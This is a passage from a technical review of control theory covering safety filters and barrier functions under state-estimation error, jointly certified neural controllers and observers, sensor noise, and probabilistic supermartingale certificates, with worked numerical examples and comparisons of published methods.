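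The hardware test used a tracked robot crossing a raised platform with two obstacles. A camera and an inertial sensor supplied its position, along with a time-varying error bound that covered the true error with 95% confidence. With zero margins, the robot fell off the platform. With fixed margins, it stayed safe but spent 35.8 seconds away from its reference path, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version. Another version, whose margins depended only on h, had performed well in simulation but violated the safety limits on the robot because its margins did not respond to the growing error.

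### One control for every possible state

Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, impose the ordinary condition directly:

A(s) + B(s)u ≥ 0 for every state s that is consistent with the estimate.

In the running example with u = −2x̂, this requirement holds for every ε up to 0.5, the true tolerance. The measurement-robust condition replaces the requirement with a simpler one that implies it, and that replacement causes the whole gap between 0.15 and 0.5.

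The requirement is difficult to enforce because it places infinitely many constraints on u, one for each s. Tan and colleagues consider the set of pairs (B(s), A(s)) over all s. For a fixed u, A + Bu is linear in the pair, so if it is non-negative at two pairs, it is non-negative at every point between them. The filter can therefore replace the set with its convex hull without excluding any safe control.

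If the convex set is a polytope, finding the worst pair for a given u is a linear program. Its dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, so the worst case is non-negative exactly when some feasible point of the dual has a non-negative value. The filter searches for u and such a point together in a single quadratic program. For an ellipsoid, the same method gives a semidefinite program, which is convex but slower to solve.

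Their first example uses the scalar plant above, with x̂ = 1 and the true state anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. At the estimate, B = 0, so the measurement-robust condition is easiest to satisfy with u = 0. Even then it requires A to be at least 0.28, but A is only 0.205, so no control satisfies it. Yet any control from about 0.48 to 2.47, including u = 2, is safe for every possible state. A is negative only at some states above 1, where B is positive, so a positive control compensates. Below 1, the same control lowers h, but A is large enough to allow it. Treating the ranges of A and B as independent ignores this relationship and again leaves no solution.

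The second example is the cart on a rail from earlier sections, with h = 1 − V. The position and speed measurements can each be wrong by up to δ. The measurement-robust condition had no solution for δ above 0.1, although the linear controller u = −p − v keeps the same set invariant for every δ up to 0.25. The set-based filter, with a 16-sided approximation of the convex set, kept the cart safe at every δ that Tan and colleagues tested.

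The guarantee requires the filter's approximation to contain all possible pairs. On a simulated Segway, Tan and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid to 1,000 sampled states, which does not prove that it contains the rest. The Segway still stayed safe under an error designed to make its state look safer than it was. Their theorem also assumes that a safe control exists at every step, and they leave open how to guarantee this.

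Near an obstacle, this assumption can fail, or satisfying it can greatly limit the robot's progress. If the robot could be on either side of the line through the obstacle's centre, it would need to steer left in some possible states and right in others. A control that is safe for all of them may have to rely on braking, so the robot can get stuck.

### Learning the barrier function

All these methods start from a barrier function that a designer already has. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related method that learns the function, and Sun and Mitra have also learned a barrier function for systems with fragile perception. In their 2022 survey, however, Dawson, Gao and Fan said they knew of no work that learned a certificate with this kind of robustness to measurement error.

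Lindemann and colleagues extend the measurement-robust condition to plants whose equations are only approximately known. They subtract one margin for errors in the plant model and another for errors in the state estimate, and both margins grow with |u|. They then learn h from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, who keeps the system safe. Each data point contains a sensor output and the expert's control input.

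The method surrounds each estimated state in the recordings with a small ball, and treats the union of the balls as the region where the expert has shown how to stay safe. It then looks for the h of smallest norm that meets three requirements:

- h is at least a fixed positive value at recorded states well inside the region.
- h is at most a fixed negative value at samples from a thin shell around the region.
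- The robust condition holds with a margin at every recorded state, under the control that the expert applied there.

The third requirement allows h to be trained without also training a controller, because the expert's control proves that a safe one exists. Once h is known, the system can use any continuous control law that satisfies the robust condition.

These requirements cover only finitely many points, so Lindemann and colleagues use the earlier covering argument to extend them to the states in between. The robust margins depend on Lipschitz constants of expressions containing h, which is not yet known. The method therefore fixes upper limits for these constants in advance, and the guarantee holds only if the learned h satisfies them.

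The result is a formal guarantee for a learned barrier function under measurement error, but its requirements are demanding. Each sensor output must determine the state, the designer must know a bound on the estimation error, and the samples must cover the region densely. Lindemann and colleagues demonstrated the approach with camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator.

### Worst-case drift with a trusted steering direction

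Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, keep a barrier function that the designer supplies and learn only the margin. They begin with a condition that combines the point-based and set-based approaches. Let A_min be the smallest value of A(s) over all possible states s. The drift-measurement-robust condition is

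A_min + B(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter uses the worst-case drift but calculates the effect of the control from the state estimate. Near an obstacle, it therefore steers towards whichever side the estimate indicates, without checking for a control that would work for both sides.

The ordinary condition at the true state splits into three parts:

A(x) + B(x)u = [A_min + B(x̂)u] + [A(x) − A_min] + [B(x) − B(x̂)]u.

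The filter keeps the first part non-negative, and the second is non-negative by the definition of A_min, so only the third can make the sum negative. After choosing u, the filter can calculate how far B(s)u could fall below B(x̂)u over the possible states. If A_min + B(x̂)u is at least as large as this gap, the control is safe for all these states. Rober and colleagues call this test an a posteriori certificate because it applies to a control already chosen. The test must succeed at every step to prove that the safe set is invariant.

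The test in effect adds the worst value of A to the worst value of Bu, as if the two were independent, so it can reject controls that the duality-based filter accepts. In the scalar example with x̂ = 1, even the drift-measurement-robust condition has no solution, because A_min = −0.1025 and B(x̂) = 0. In the running example, u = −2x̂ satisfies the condition for errors up to 0.29 but passes the certificate only for errors up to 0.19.

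| Condition | What it uses to bound the effect of the error | Error certified for u = −2x̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Lipschitz constants of A and B | 0.15 |
| Rober and colleagues, with certificate | Separate worst cases of A and Bu | 0.19 |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Lipschitz constant of the controller | Just under 0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Joint range of A and B | 0.5 |

Near an obstacle, the certificate is most likely to fail when the state estimate leaves unclear which side the robot is on. The gradient of B(s) then points in different directions for different possible states, so a control chosen from the estimate could be wrong. The drift-measurement-robust filter makes progress by selecting one side, but generally without a guarantee that the choice is safe.

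### A learned margin

Finding A_min requires an optimisation at every step, and the worst case may be too cautious. The neural measurement-robust barrier function replaces the correction for the drift with the output of a network, ρ:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ρ(x̂, ε) ≥ 0.

The network receives the estimate and a separate error bound for each state variable, so one network can handle different levels of error. Its last layer ensures that ρ is never negative.

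In training, the network first learns to reproduce A(x̂) − A_min, which a gradient search calculates at random estimates. Rober and colleagues then simulate whole trajectories with the filter in the loop and adjust the network by differentiating through the simulation. The loss penalises true states inside the unsafe set or within a small buffer of it, departures from the control that the robot would otherwise apply, and the size of ρ. The margin can therefore shrink wherever the trajectories stay outside the buffer.

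The second stage also stops tying ρ to the worst case, so ρ can fall below A(x̂) − A_min. The learned filter therefore has no formal guarantee, and only experiments support its safety.

### Simulations and robot trials

The first experiment used a robot moving in a plane, controlled through its acceleration. The robot had to travel about 4 m to a goal behind a circular obstacle of radius 0.25 m. Rober and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories for each filter at each of six error levels, from ε = 0 to 0.5. The state estimate could be wrong by up to ε metres in each position coordinate and up to ε/2 metres per second in each velocity coordinate.

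Neither new filter allowed a collision at any level. The adaptive filter of Daş and colleagues had no collisions up to ε = 0.2 but failed increasingly often from 0.3. The duality-based filter reached the goal slowly and sometimes ran out of time, because it had trouble choosing a side. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the learned filter was as fast as the adaptive one. GUARDIAN, another set-based filter, often got stuck, but the task did not meet its assumptions.

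The second experiment used a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which also had to stay within altitude and tilt limits. The table shows the results at ε = 0.3, again from 1,000 trajectories per filter.

| Filter | Unsafe | Out of time | Average time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
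| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, adaptive | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality-based | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Neural measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The duality-based filter was as safe as the two new ones. Unlike the duality-based filter, the new filters always reached the goal in time. The drift-measurement-robust filter needed about a twentieth as much computation as the duality-based one, and the learned filter about an eightieth. The comparison did not include the measurement-robust condition of Dean and colleagues.

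If 1,000 independent trials contain no failure, the true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for errors of the kind tested. Here each trajectory had one random bias that stayed constant. Such a bias shifts the obstacle's apparent position by a fixed amount, so a filter that uses the estimate to choose which side to pass on can keep to its choice. An error that changes during the approach could keep reversing that choice, as in the earlier example of the robot that zigzags into an obstacle. The learned filter was also trained on constant random biases, the same kind of error used in the tests.

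Rober and colleagues then ran the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a space with two obstacles. The robot navigated by its own odometry, which underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. The researchers also shifted its estimated sideways position by 15 cm. The robot made ten runs with each filter, from evenly spaced starting positions. It stayed safe in 7 runs with the standard filter, hitting the first obstacle once and the second twice, and in all 10 with the learned filter.

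Each filter had only ten runs, and if the two were equally safe, the standard filter would still have all three collisions about one time in ten by chance. The recorded paths are stronger evidence because they show how the errors caused the collisions. In one run, the sideways shift put the estimate on the wrong side of the first obstacle. In another, the robot had travelled further than estimated and hit the second. The learned filter avoided both problems, but the researchers had given it an error bound set to cover the shift and the growing drift.

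## Can a state estimator be certified together with the controller?

A single certificate can cover both a neural controller and the observer that supplies its state estimate. Researchers have verified such certificates for nonlinear systems, but only with noise-free sensors.

### Why two separate proofs can fail

In the running example with 0.1-second steps, suppose the sensor output is y = x and the observer updates its estimate by

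x̂⁺ = 1.1x̂ + 0.1u + 0.6(y − x̂).

The first two terms predict the next state from the plant's equation, and the last corrects the prediction by a multiple of the gap between the actual and expected outputs. (With only one state variable the controller could use y directly, but the example keeps the arithmetic short.) With u = −2x̂, the state and the error e = x̂ − x follow

x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.2e, e⁺ = 0.5e.

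The error halves at every step, regardless of the state and control, so its effect on x fades and x converges. The same argument works for every linear system. If the controller stabilises the plant when it receives the exact state, and the observer's error converges to zero, then the combined system is stable. This result, the separation principle, lets engineers design the controller and the observer independently.

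In a nonlinear system, the state can go to infinity before the error has had time to vanish. Consider the plant

dx/dt = −x + x²(z + u), dz/dt = −z,

with a sensor that measures only x. Given the exact state, the controller u = −z leaves dx/dt = −x, which is stable. An observer can copy the second equation, dẑ/dt = −ẑ, so that its error e = ẑ − z decays as e^(−t). But with u = −ẑ the first equation becomes dx/dt = −x − x²e. From x = 1, z = 3 and ẑ = 0, x reaches infinity after 0.55 seconds, when the error has shrunk only from 3 to 1.7 in size. This happens from every start where −x·e is greater than 2.

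Smaller errors are harmless here. More generally, if the linear approximations of the controlled plant and the observer are stable at the target, the combined system is stable sufficiently close to it. A joint proof has to establish how far from the target this remains true and how large the initial estimation error can be.

A different obstacle arises when the outputs do not determine the state at the target. *New perspectives on output feedback stabilization at an unobservable target* (2020) discusses plants for which some controls make the state impossible to determine from the outputs. For example, a vehicle that measures only its bearing to a landmark can work out its distance while it moves sideways, but not once it has stopped. If the target requires it to stop, stabilising the vehicle conflicts with estimating its position. Some controllers for such plants add small perturbations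 to the control to keep the outputs informative.

### When separation holds

A faster observer reduces the risk of a blow-up. If the error in the example above decayed as e^(−kt), the limit on −x·e would rise from 2 to 1 + k. *Output Feedback Control for Stabilizable and Incompletely Observable Nonlinear Systems* proves more generally that, as the observer becomes faster, the trajectories approach those of the controller with exact state feedback, provided that the designer knows the plant's equations perfectly.

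However, fast observers amplify sensor noise. To estimate speed from position readings, a fast observer in effect divides the difference between two readings by the short time τ between them. If each reading can be wrong by 1 mm and τ is 0.01 seconds, the estimated speed can be wrong by 0.2 m/s. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that such observers can also produce large temporary peaks, and sometimes send the state to infinity in finite time.

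Their own theorem avoids fast observers by requiring contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. Suppose the plant contracts at rate c_K under exact state feedback and the observer contracts at rate c_O. If the controller and the plant also have finite Lipschitz constants L_π and L_u, then in suitable norms

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|e^(−c_O t),

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−c_K t) + L_u L_π |e(0)| β(t),

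where β(t) = (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O) when the rates differ, and the target is x = 0.

In the continuous-time running example, the observer dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + 3(y − x̂) gives c_K = 1, c_O = 2 and L_u L_π = 2. The function β peaks at ¼ after 0.7 seconds, so an initial error of 1 moves the state by at most 0.5 before its effect dies out. The theorem does not apply to the plant that blew up, because its control is multiplied by x², so no finite L_u holds for all x.

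*Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (2014) proves a separation principle for plants that are "universally stabilizable and detectable", which roughly means that a controller can stabilise any trajectory, not just the target, and an observer can estimate it. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves a discrete-time separation principle for structured state-space models, a type of learned plant model. Many plants fail such conditions. A pendulum with a weak motor must first swing away from its target, so its trajectories cannot all approach one another steadily.

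### One certificate for the state and the error

Yang and colleagues make no such assumption about the plant. They train a controller, an observer and a Lyapunov function together, then verify the result on a bounded region. Their observer is

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − c(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0),

where φ is a neural network. The plant model f predicts the next state and φ corrects the prediction. If the estimate is exact, then y = c(x̂), the two φ terms cancel, and the next estimate is exact too. The classical Luenberger observer has the same structure, with a fixed matrix in place of the network.

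The controller u = π(x̂, y) receives the sensor output as well as the estimate. Two different true states can have the same estimate, and the output helps the controller distinguish them.

Since x̂ = x + e and y = c(x), the control is u = π(x + e, c(x)) and the closed loop becomes

x⁺ = f(x, u),

e⁺ = f(x + e, u) − f(x, u) + φ(x + e, c(x) − c(x + e)) − φ(x + e, 0).

The right-hand sides depend only on x and e, so we can treat the pair ξ = (x, e) as the state of a larger system and look for one function V(x, e) that is zero only when x is at the target and the estimate is perfect. Training and verification then work as they do for state feedback, with V required to decrease only inside the certified sublevel set.

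For the running example, V = |x| + ½|e| is such a function, because its next value is at most

0.9|x| + 0.2|e| + ½(0.5|e|) = 0.9V.

The weight on |e| has to be large enough to cover the rise in |x| that the error causes. With V = |x| + 0.1|e| instead, starting from x = 0 and e = 1, V rises from 0.1 to 0.25 in one step.

The certified region contains pairs of states and estimates, so whether a starting state is covered depends on the initial estimate. In the example, where the region is V < 1, the initial error must be less than 0.4 if |x| starts at 0.8, but it can be anything less than 1.6 if |x| starts at 0.2. An engineer therefore needs a bound on the initial error to use the certificate.

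Training adds an observer loss, the sum of |x̂⁺ − x⁺| over random pairs from the training box. Yang and colleagues found that without this term, training easily diverges and the observer becomes unstable. One likely reason is that the violation loss is zero outside the sublevel set, so it doesn't penalize inaccurate estimates there.

They must also choose which pairs of state x and estimation error e the region should grow to include. They take these pairs from a level set of xᵀSx + eᵀP⁻¹e, where S comes from the linear-quadratic regulator and P is a long-run variance at the target. The region should therefore grow to include larger initial errors in the variables with larger variance.

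### The pendulum and the quadrotor

The first test uses a pendulum with a sensor for its angle but not its speed. Its motor supplies at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19° of upright. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, took 94 seconds to prove that V decreases over the four variables of the joint state.

The second test is a planar quadrotor that must stay 1 m above the ground. Its lidar measures distance along six rays, spread over 27° on either side of its body's downward axis, and caps readings at 5 m. Sum-of-squares methods need polynomials, so they cannot handle this sensor. Horizontal position and speed do not matter for the task, which leaves four state variables and four errors.

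Shi and colleagues later applied their training on boxes to the same two systems, again with exact sensor outputs. The table gives their measurements of the size of each certified region.

| | Pendulum, angle only | Quadrotor, six lidar rays |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the joint state | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
| Verification time, Yang and colleagues | 94 s | 8.9 h |
| Verification time, Shi and colleagues | 5.3 s | 0.8 h |
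| Region size, Yang and colleagues | 6.3 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Region size, Shi and colleagues | 12.2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The quadrotor's regions are small even for eight dimensions. The training box allows height deviations of up to 10 cm, tilts of up to 36° and initial errors half as large, and has a volume of about 0.001. A box with the training box's proportions would need sides 23% as long to match the volume of Yang and colleagues' region, and 43% as long to match Shi and colleagues'. The 164-fold gain in volume therefore a little less than doubles the length in each direction.

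In simulation, the quadrotor also recovered from estimation errors much larger than the proof covers. Yang and colleagues show a run in which the initial height estimate is wrong by 50 cm, ten times the limit of the training box.

### What sensor noise would require

Yang and colleagues consider uncertainty only in the initial conditions, so their proof covers an error in the first estimate, which the observer steadily removes, but not noise that keeps adding new errors.

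Suppose instead that the sensors return

y = c(x) + v,

where the noise v can take any value in a box, with |vᵢ| ≤ v̄ᵢ for sensor i. The noise enters both the controller and the observer. Even at the target with a perfect estimate, the control becomes π(0, c(0) + v) and the observer adds φ(0, v) − φ(0, 0) to its estimate. Unless these changes happen to have no effect, the pair moves away from the target and V rises from zero. No certificate can then prove convergence to the target itself, only to a neighbourhood of it.

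Let F(ξ, v) be the next pair, B the training box, and ρ₀ < ρ two levels of V. For every ξ in B and every v in the noise box, the verifier would have to prove three conditions:

- If V(ξ) ≤ ρ, then F(ξ, v) is in B.
- If ρ₀ ≤ V(ξ) ≤ ρ, then V(F(ξ, v)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(ξ).
- If V(ξ) ≤ ρ₀, then V(F(ξ, v)) ≤ ρ₀.

The part of B where V ≤ ρ is then forward invariant. Every trajectory that starts there enters the smaller set V ≤ ρ₀ within ln(ρ/ρ₀)/ln(1/(1 − κ)) steps, rounded up, and stays in it. Both results hold however the noise changes from step to step, because the conditions hold for every v at every step.

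In the running example, noise changes the error equation to e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.6v, and the next value of V is at most 0.9V + 0.3|v|. For |v| ≤ 0.1, the conditions hold with ρ = 1, ρ₀ = 0.6 and κ = 0.05, so V falls to 0.6 within ten steps. With a smaller κ, ρ₀ can approach 0.3 but not go below it, because a constant v of 0.1 leads to x = −0.24 and e = 0.12, where V = 0.3. Without the observer, the state under u = −2y would settle at x = −0.2, so this observer makes a constant bias slightly more harmful. The set V ≤ 1 stays invariant for |v| up to 1/3.

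Each noisy sensor adds one input to the verification problem. The pendulum would need five inputs instead of four, which is probably feasible because Junnarkar and colleagues verified a pendulum certificate with five inputs in 26 minutes, including the search for the largest ρ. Their inputs were two plant variables, two controller memory variables and one torque disturbance. Their theorem allows the disturbance to enter anywhere in the next-state function, so the disturbance could also represent sensor noise.

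The quadrotor would need 14 inputs, or nine if all six rays shared the same error. Shi and colleagues' verifier already visited 2.7 billion boxes without noise, and halving each of the six noise ranges once would multiply the number of boxes by 64. But the noisy condition removes one difficulty, because it does not require V to decrease in the set V ≤ ρ₀ around the target, where the noise-free condition has almost no margin.

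### Proofs by linear matrix inequality

An older approach avoids splitting the region into boxes. It uses a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to be positive or negative definite. A single LMI can prove that the Lyapunov function decreases at every state. *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2022) derives one using only the fact that the graph of each activation function in a network lies between two straight lines.

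One of their theorems covers a neural controller and a neural observer together, using a quadratic V over the same pair (x, e) that Yang and colleagues later used. It proves exponential convergence from every initial state, but only for linear plants with noise-free output measurements. For nonlinear plants, they certify only the observer and assume that some control keeps the state bounded.

The matrix in the linear matrix inequality (LMI) grows with the number of neurons, which makes large networks difficult to handle. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the observer in two stages. They first penalise violations of the Lyapunov condition at sampled errors, then adjust the network until the LMI holds. For an observer with 576 neurons, a standard LMI solver failed, gradient descent on the LMI alone took 2,210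 seconds, and the two-stage method took 895 seconds.

The observer estimates both the state and an unknown disturbance, such as the cushion of air under a drone near the ground. In a simulated landing, subtracting the estimated disturbance from the thrust reduced the tracking error from 2.20 m to 0.15 m. The certificate covers only the observer's error, not the controller that uses the estimates. It also assumes exact outputs and a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes.

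Noise could be a particular problem for this design. The observer divides the gap between actual and predicted outputs by a small number s before passing it to the network, which also multiplies sensor noise by 1/s. A smaller s brings the certified error closer to zero but amplifies the noise more. The paper lists severe noise among the conditions that may make both the estimates and the certificate less useful.

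Its test that comes closest to sensor error randomly changes both the plant's matrix and the matrix that maps the state to the outputs. When the changes were half the size of the original matrices, the system stayed within its limits in 56% of trials with the largest network and 49% with a linear observer.

### Work that includes sensor noise

Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, include bounded sensor noise in their stability theorem. They train a recurrent network with internal memory z to imitate a slower controller and its observer. The network maps sensor outputs directly to controls, so z replaces an explicit state estimate.

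A candidate Lyapunov function V is trained with the network over the pair ξ = (x, z), measured relative to its target. The theorem requires

τV(ξ₂) + V(ξ₁) ≤ (1 + τ)V(ξ₀) − S(ξ₀) + α(v) + c

along every trajectory, where ξ₀, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are successive pairs and S is positive away from the target. The term α(v) grows with the noise at the two steps, and c ≥ 0 is a constant. For τ > 0, V may rise for one step if it falls enough over two. The state then settles in a neighbourhood whose size depends on the noise and on c.

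Xie and colleagues test this condition on random closed-loop simulations of a chemical reactor, which supports a high-probability guarantee. They do not verify the condition over the whole region, which they say is not their aim.

Other researchers include noise but study the observer separately. The neural observer for the Van der Pol oscillator discussed earlier has a certified error bound under sensor noise. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) gives conditions under which noise has a bounded effect on the estimate. These conditions held at all sampled points for noise up to 0.0001 on the Van der Pol oscillator and 0.01 on the Lorenz system, but the paper leaves verification between samples to future work. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) learns the plant model, the observer and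 a Lyapunov function for the observer together, and adjusts the observer's correction term to satisfy the Lyapunov inequality. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses reachable sets instead of a trained certificate.

None of the methods in the next table verifies a learned controller under bounded sensor noise throughout a region.

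| Method | Sensor outputs | What the guarantee covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Exact | Controller and observer, linear plant | LMI |
| Yang and colleagues | Exact | Controller and observer, nonlinear plant | α,β-CROWN |
| Shi and colleagues | Exact | Controller and observer, nonlinear plant | α,β-CROWN |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Exact | Observer only | LMI |
| Xie and colleagues | Bounded noise | Controller with memory | Random simulations |
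| *Residual-Corrected* observers | Bounded noise | Observer only | Samples |

The estimator and controller could also be certified with two separate proofs. The first would show that under bounded noise, the observer's error never exceeds some ε, whatever control input the plant receives. The second would show that the controller's certificate tolerates every estimation error up to ε. In the running example, noise of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.12 if the initial error is also within that bound, and the state settles within 0.24, the same as before. In a nonlinear system, the second proof would have to cover errors that the observer never produces at a given state, so a joint certificate could tolerate more noise.

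## Does it matter whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker?

A certificate that tolerates every measurement error up to ε covers both random noise and deliberate attacks, as long as neither exceeds ε. Random errors usually do less harm than the worst case because they partly cancel, but Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so they can exceed any ε. An attacker who takes over a sensor can too, and then only the remaining sensors can protect the system.

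In the discrete-time running example, x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.2e. Suppose the errors are independent from one step to the next, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The variance of the state then settles at the value s² for which

s² = 0.81s² + 0.04σ²,

which gives s ≈ 0.46σ. A constant bias ε moves the state 2ε from the target, more than four times as far when ε = σ. In both cases the effect of each error shrinks by a tenth per step, but the effects of a bias all have the same sign and add up.

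Random errors cancel less when they are not independent. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when a sensor's calibration drifts, the spread is 1.42σ. The spread approaches 2σ as the correlation approaches 1.

| Errors in the measurement | Long-run effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation σ | Spread of 0.46σ |
| Random, correlation 0.9 | Spread of 1.42σ |
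| Constant bias ε | Offset of 2ε |
| Chosen by an attacker, at most ε | Offset of up to 2ε |
| Chosen by an attacker, no limit | No bound |

An attacker who can add errors of size at most ε can do no more damage here than a constant bias of that size, because |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.2ε for any sequence of errors.

### Certificates that hold on average

Under random noise, V may rise at some steps even if the controller works well. A supermartingale certificate therefore requires V to fall, or at least not to rise, on average. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe these certificates as the probabilistic analogues of Lyapunov and barrier functions.

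Suppose V is never negative, and at every state its average next value is at most its current value. Let c be a level that V reaches or exceeds at every unsafe state. Follow the system until V first reaches c, or for N steps if it doesn't. The average value of V at the end is at most V(x₀), because no step raises it on average. If P is the probability of reaching c, the trajectories that do so contribute at least cP to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore

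P ≤ V(x₀)/c.

The bound is the same for every N, so it also limits the probability of ever reaching c. This is Ville's inequality. For example, if V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 20 at every unsafe state, the system stays safe with probability at least 95%.

If V also falls by at least ζ on average at every step outside the goal, the system takes at most V(x₀)/ζ steps on average to reach the goal or level c. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train a neural certificate of this kind in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Their method can train the controller along with the certificate, or verify or adjust an existing controller.

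The running example fits this theory if the sensor becomes more accurate near the target. Let the error be e = ηx, where η is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1, drawn independently at each step. The next state is (0.9 − 0.2η)x, so V = x² falls on average to 0.85V. From x = 0.5, the probability of ever leaving the safe set |x| ≤ 1 is therefore at most 0.25. The function V = x⁴ also falls on average, to 0.855V, and lowers the bound to 0.0625.

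The noise in this example comes from the sensor, but in most research on these certificates the noise is in the plant and the controller receives the exact state. The same theory can cover independent sensor errors, because once the controller is fixed, f(x, π(x + e)) is a system with a random input e. If the errors are correlated, the certificate must also depend on the current error.

Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* that the probability of staying safe in continuous time is at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V strictly decreases on average everywhere except the target, the state also converges to the target with at least this probability. They train V on a version of Zubov's equation for random systems and verify it with dReal. In their simulations of a Van der Pol oscillator, noise sometimes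 helped the state converge. More than 10% of 10,000 trajectories converged from a start outside the noise-free region of attraction.

All these probabilities depend on the assumed noise distribution. Giacobbe and colleagues monitor a certificate in operation by placing imaginary bets against it. In their example, a robot moves 1 cm towards its target with probability ¾ at each step and slips back 1 cm with probability ¼, so its distance from the target is a valid certificate. Suppose a monitor starts with wealth 1 and multiplies it by 1.75 after each slip and by 0.75 after each forward step. If the slip probability is ¼, the average wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality an alarm set to go off when wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If a slope raises the slip probability to ½, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 34 steps.

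This monitor needs the true state, so false measurements could mislead it as well as the controller.

### Gaussian noise and bounded sets

If the sensor noise in the running example has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, the average next value of V = x² is 0.81x² + 0.04σ². This exceeds x² when |x| < 0.46σ, so V rises on average near the target.

No choice of V can guarantee that the state stays in the safe set |x| ≤ 1 for all time. From x = 0, a single error larger than 5 in magnitude takes the state out of the set, and an exit is more likely from any other safe state. For σ = 1, a Gaussian error is that large with probability p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of staying in the set for N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

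The same argument works for any bounded set if there are a number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that, from every state in the set, the noise drives the state out within N steps with probability at least p. Limiting the control does not always prevent such exits. If the controller u = −2x̂ is clipped to ±2, five sufficiently wrong measurements in a row still take the state from the target to beyond 1. However, in the earlier example x⁺ = 0.5x + u with u clipped to ±0.3, no sequence of sensor errors can push a state that starts at zero beyond 0.6.

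An exit that is certain eventually may still be very unlikely in practice. With σ = 0.3, about a tenth of the errors exceed 0.5, the largest constant bias that the safe set tolerates. Yet a state that starts at the target has at most about a 0.01% chance of leaving the safe set within a year. This bound is the sum of the probabilities that |x| > 1 at each step. With σ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a bound of 47% for a single hour.

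Useful guarantees against persistent Gaussian noise therefore cover a finite time. If the average next value of V is at most V(x) + c, then V + c × (steps remaining) is a supermartingale. The probability that V reaches ρ within N steps is then at most

(V(x₀) + Nc)/ρ.

In the running example, c = 0.04σ², so if σ = 0.1 and the system starts at the target, the bound for the first 100 steps is 4%. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a different condition to guarantee safety with a chosen probability over a finite number of steps. Another option is to assume bounded noise. If no error in the running example can exceed 0.5, the safe set is invariant for all time.

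The infinite-time guarantee of Žikelić and colleagues does not contradict the exit argument, because it applies only until the system reaches its goal. Su and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at the target, so the state can settle there. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) makes the same assumption to guarantee that the system reaches a goal region and stays in it. But its pendulum test uses constant noise, so the guarantee of staying in the region does not apply to that test.

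### A refuted theorem about safety for all time

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed a much stronger result for barrier functions in continuous time. It considered controllers that know the exact state and controllers that receive measurements with Gaussian noise. For controllers that know the exact state, it claimed that the system stays safe for all time with probability 1 if the barrier function h changes at an average rate of at least −h throughout the safe set.

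*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample. Let x be pure Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and let h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h is positive, but x soon falls below zero. The original proof divided time into intervals between successive crossings of a level. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so these intervals need not cover all future time.

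The running example is another counterexample when noise of strength σ is added to the plant, so that dx = −x dt + σ dW, where W is Brownian motion. The average rate of change of h = 1 − x² is then 2x² − σ², which is at least −h throughout the safe set for any σ up to 1. But the state has a long-run standard deviation of 0.71σ and is certain to leave the set eventually.

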